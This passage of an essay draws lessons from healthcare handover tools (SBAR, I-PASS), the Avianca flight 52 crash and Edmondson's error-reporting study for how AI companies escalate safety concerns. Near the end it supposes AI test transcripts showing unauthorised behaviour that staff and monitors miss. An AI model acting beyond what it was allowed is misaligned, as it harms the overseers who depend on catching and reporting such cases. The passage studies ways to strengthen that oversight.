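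Stricter tests have given mixed results. In a randomised trial described by AHRQ, doctors in seven German intensive care wards used an extended version of SBAR on a tablet during some periods and an unrelated checklist during others. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly. In a simulation with 20 pairs of nurses and doctors, SBAR did not improve communication, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool to improve after-hours nurse-physician phone communication*. But a study at two anaesthesia clinics, which had a comparison group, did find improvements, according to PSNet's *SBAR improves communication and safety climate and decreases incident reports*.

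People may not use SBAR as intended. Lo, Rotteau and Shojania (2021), in *Can SBAR be implemented with high fidelity and does it improve communication*, reviewed 28 controlled studies and found large improvements in SBAR use only in classrooms. Ten of the studies measured patient outcomes, but none of those ten also checked how closely staff followed SBAR or how clear their messages were. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* describes two nursing homes where staff used SBAR inconsistently and saw it as something management expected of them. The home with a customised version used it to record a much smaller share of its communications than the home with the standard version did.

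AHRQ found somewhat better evidence for I-PASS, another format for handovers. An I-PASS handover ends with the recipient summarising the information, so the sender can catch a misunderstanding at once. In nine paediatric training programmes, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after hospitals introduced I-PASS along with workshops, observation and feedback. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the people who developed I-PASS, and neither of the two randomised trials found a significant benefit for patients.

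An AI company could still reasonably adopt a short template like SBAR, because it takes little effort and the mistakes it targets do happen. Asking the recipient to repeat the main point would take another minute. The hospital results suggest that staff would also need practice and that somebody would have to check that they were using the template.

### Avianca flight 52 and the word "emergency"

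Everyday language can also slow a warning. On 25 January 1990, air traffic controllers kept Avianca flight 52 from Colombia circling for about an hour and a quarter because of bad weather and heavy traffic. The plane ran out of fuel on its way to Kennedy Airport in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

The first officer, who was handling the radio, reported the fuel shortage. He said that the plane needed "priority", that it could wait only about five more minutes, and that it could no longer reach Boston, its alternative airport. Another controller passed on the five-minute limit but had not heard the rest. After a failed attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to say that they had an emergency. The first officer acknowledged a new heading and added that they were running out of fuel, but he did not use the word "emergency".

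Controllers could not tell from the plain words "we're running out of fuel" that this plane had to land first, because many planes are low on fuel when they arrive. The word "emergency" would have made that clear. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to communicate an emergency in time. It listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor, along with poor management of the traffic. Some Avianca pilots had the impression from their training that controllers would treat "priority" and "emergency" as the same thing.

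Deference to his captain does not easily explain the first officer's wording, because the captain had asked for the stronger word. The first officer may have thought he had already conveyed the urgency.

Since 2012, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has had two standard phrases for this situation. "Minimum fuel" means that any further delay may force the plane to land with less than its required reserve. "Mayday fuel" declares an emergency because the crew now expects to land with less than that reserve. Pilots can compare the fuel they expect to have at landing with the required reserve and say the matching phrase, without finding their own words to persuade a busy controller.

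These phrases are jargon, since a passenger would not know the exact difference between them. They work because both sender and recipient have learned what they mean, and the recipient knows how to respond. NASA's "mandatory need" had no shared meaning. An AI company could define "stop request" to mean that the recipient must pause the test within 30 minutes or name the person who refused. Staff would need to practise using the phrase, and contractors would need to learn it too.

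People would stop taking the phrase seriously if it were used for every odd result. Pilots have some reason not to overuse theirs, because declaring an emergency disrupts other flights and they may have to explain it afterwards. A company would have to discourage careless requests without punishing honest mistakes, or employees would go back to milder wording.

### When more reports are a good sign

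In a 1996 study, Edmondson compared eight units in two hospitals. The units whose nurses thought more highly of their manager and their teamwork had more recorded medication errors. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors.

She suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who did not know the error figures then observed the units and interviewed the staff, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors each team had really made, but it is a good reason not to treat a high count as proof of poor work.

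Suppose one AI team has 40 worrying incidents in a year and reports 4 of them, while another has 20 and reports 12. An executive who sees only the reports will think the second team has three times as many incidents, although it has half as many. If she praises the first team for its low number, the second will learn to report less.

Research on reporting has the same difficulty. The study at the anaesthesia clinics counted a fall in incident reports as a benefit of SBAR, but staff may have made fewer mistakes or reported fewer of them. The safety climate improved at the same time, which makes it less likely that staff had become more afraid to report, but they may have reported less for other reasons.

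It is easier for AI companies than for hospitals to check how many incidents go unreported, because a test usually leaves a full transcript. Reviewers can read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and check how many of the cases of unauthorised behaviour they find had been reported. If they find 10 cases and only 2 had been reported, staff and monitors are missing most cases or not reporting them. If reviewers still find about 10 cases per 1,000 the following year, but staff had reported 6 of them, the rise in reports is good news.

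### An experiment for AI teams

None of these researchers tested people who build AI. A company could run such an experiment cheaply by giving its on-call responders an invented incident during a drill. It would randomly give each responder one of four messages describing the same facts in security terms, alignment terms, plain words, or plain words arranged as SBAR. It would record who paused the test, whom they contacted and how long they took. Half the messages could appear to come from a contractor and half from a senior researcher, to see whether rank mattered.

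With 60 responders, each wording would reach 15 people, which is enough to detect only large differences. If 3 of 15 people paused the test after reading the security version and 11 of 15 paused it after reading the plain version, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between 6 and 8 would be little evidence that the wording mattered.

The drill should also include some harmless incidents, to check that the wording doesn't make people stop work when nothing is wrong. Responders in a drill have no release date to meet, so they might readily pause a pretend test but hesitate to pause a real one that a senior colleague wants to finish.
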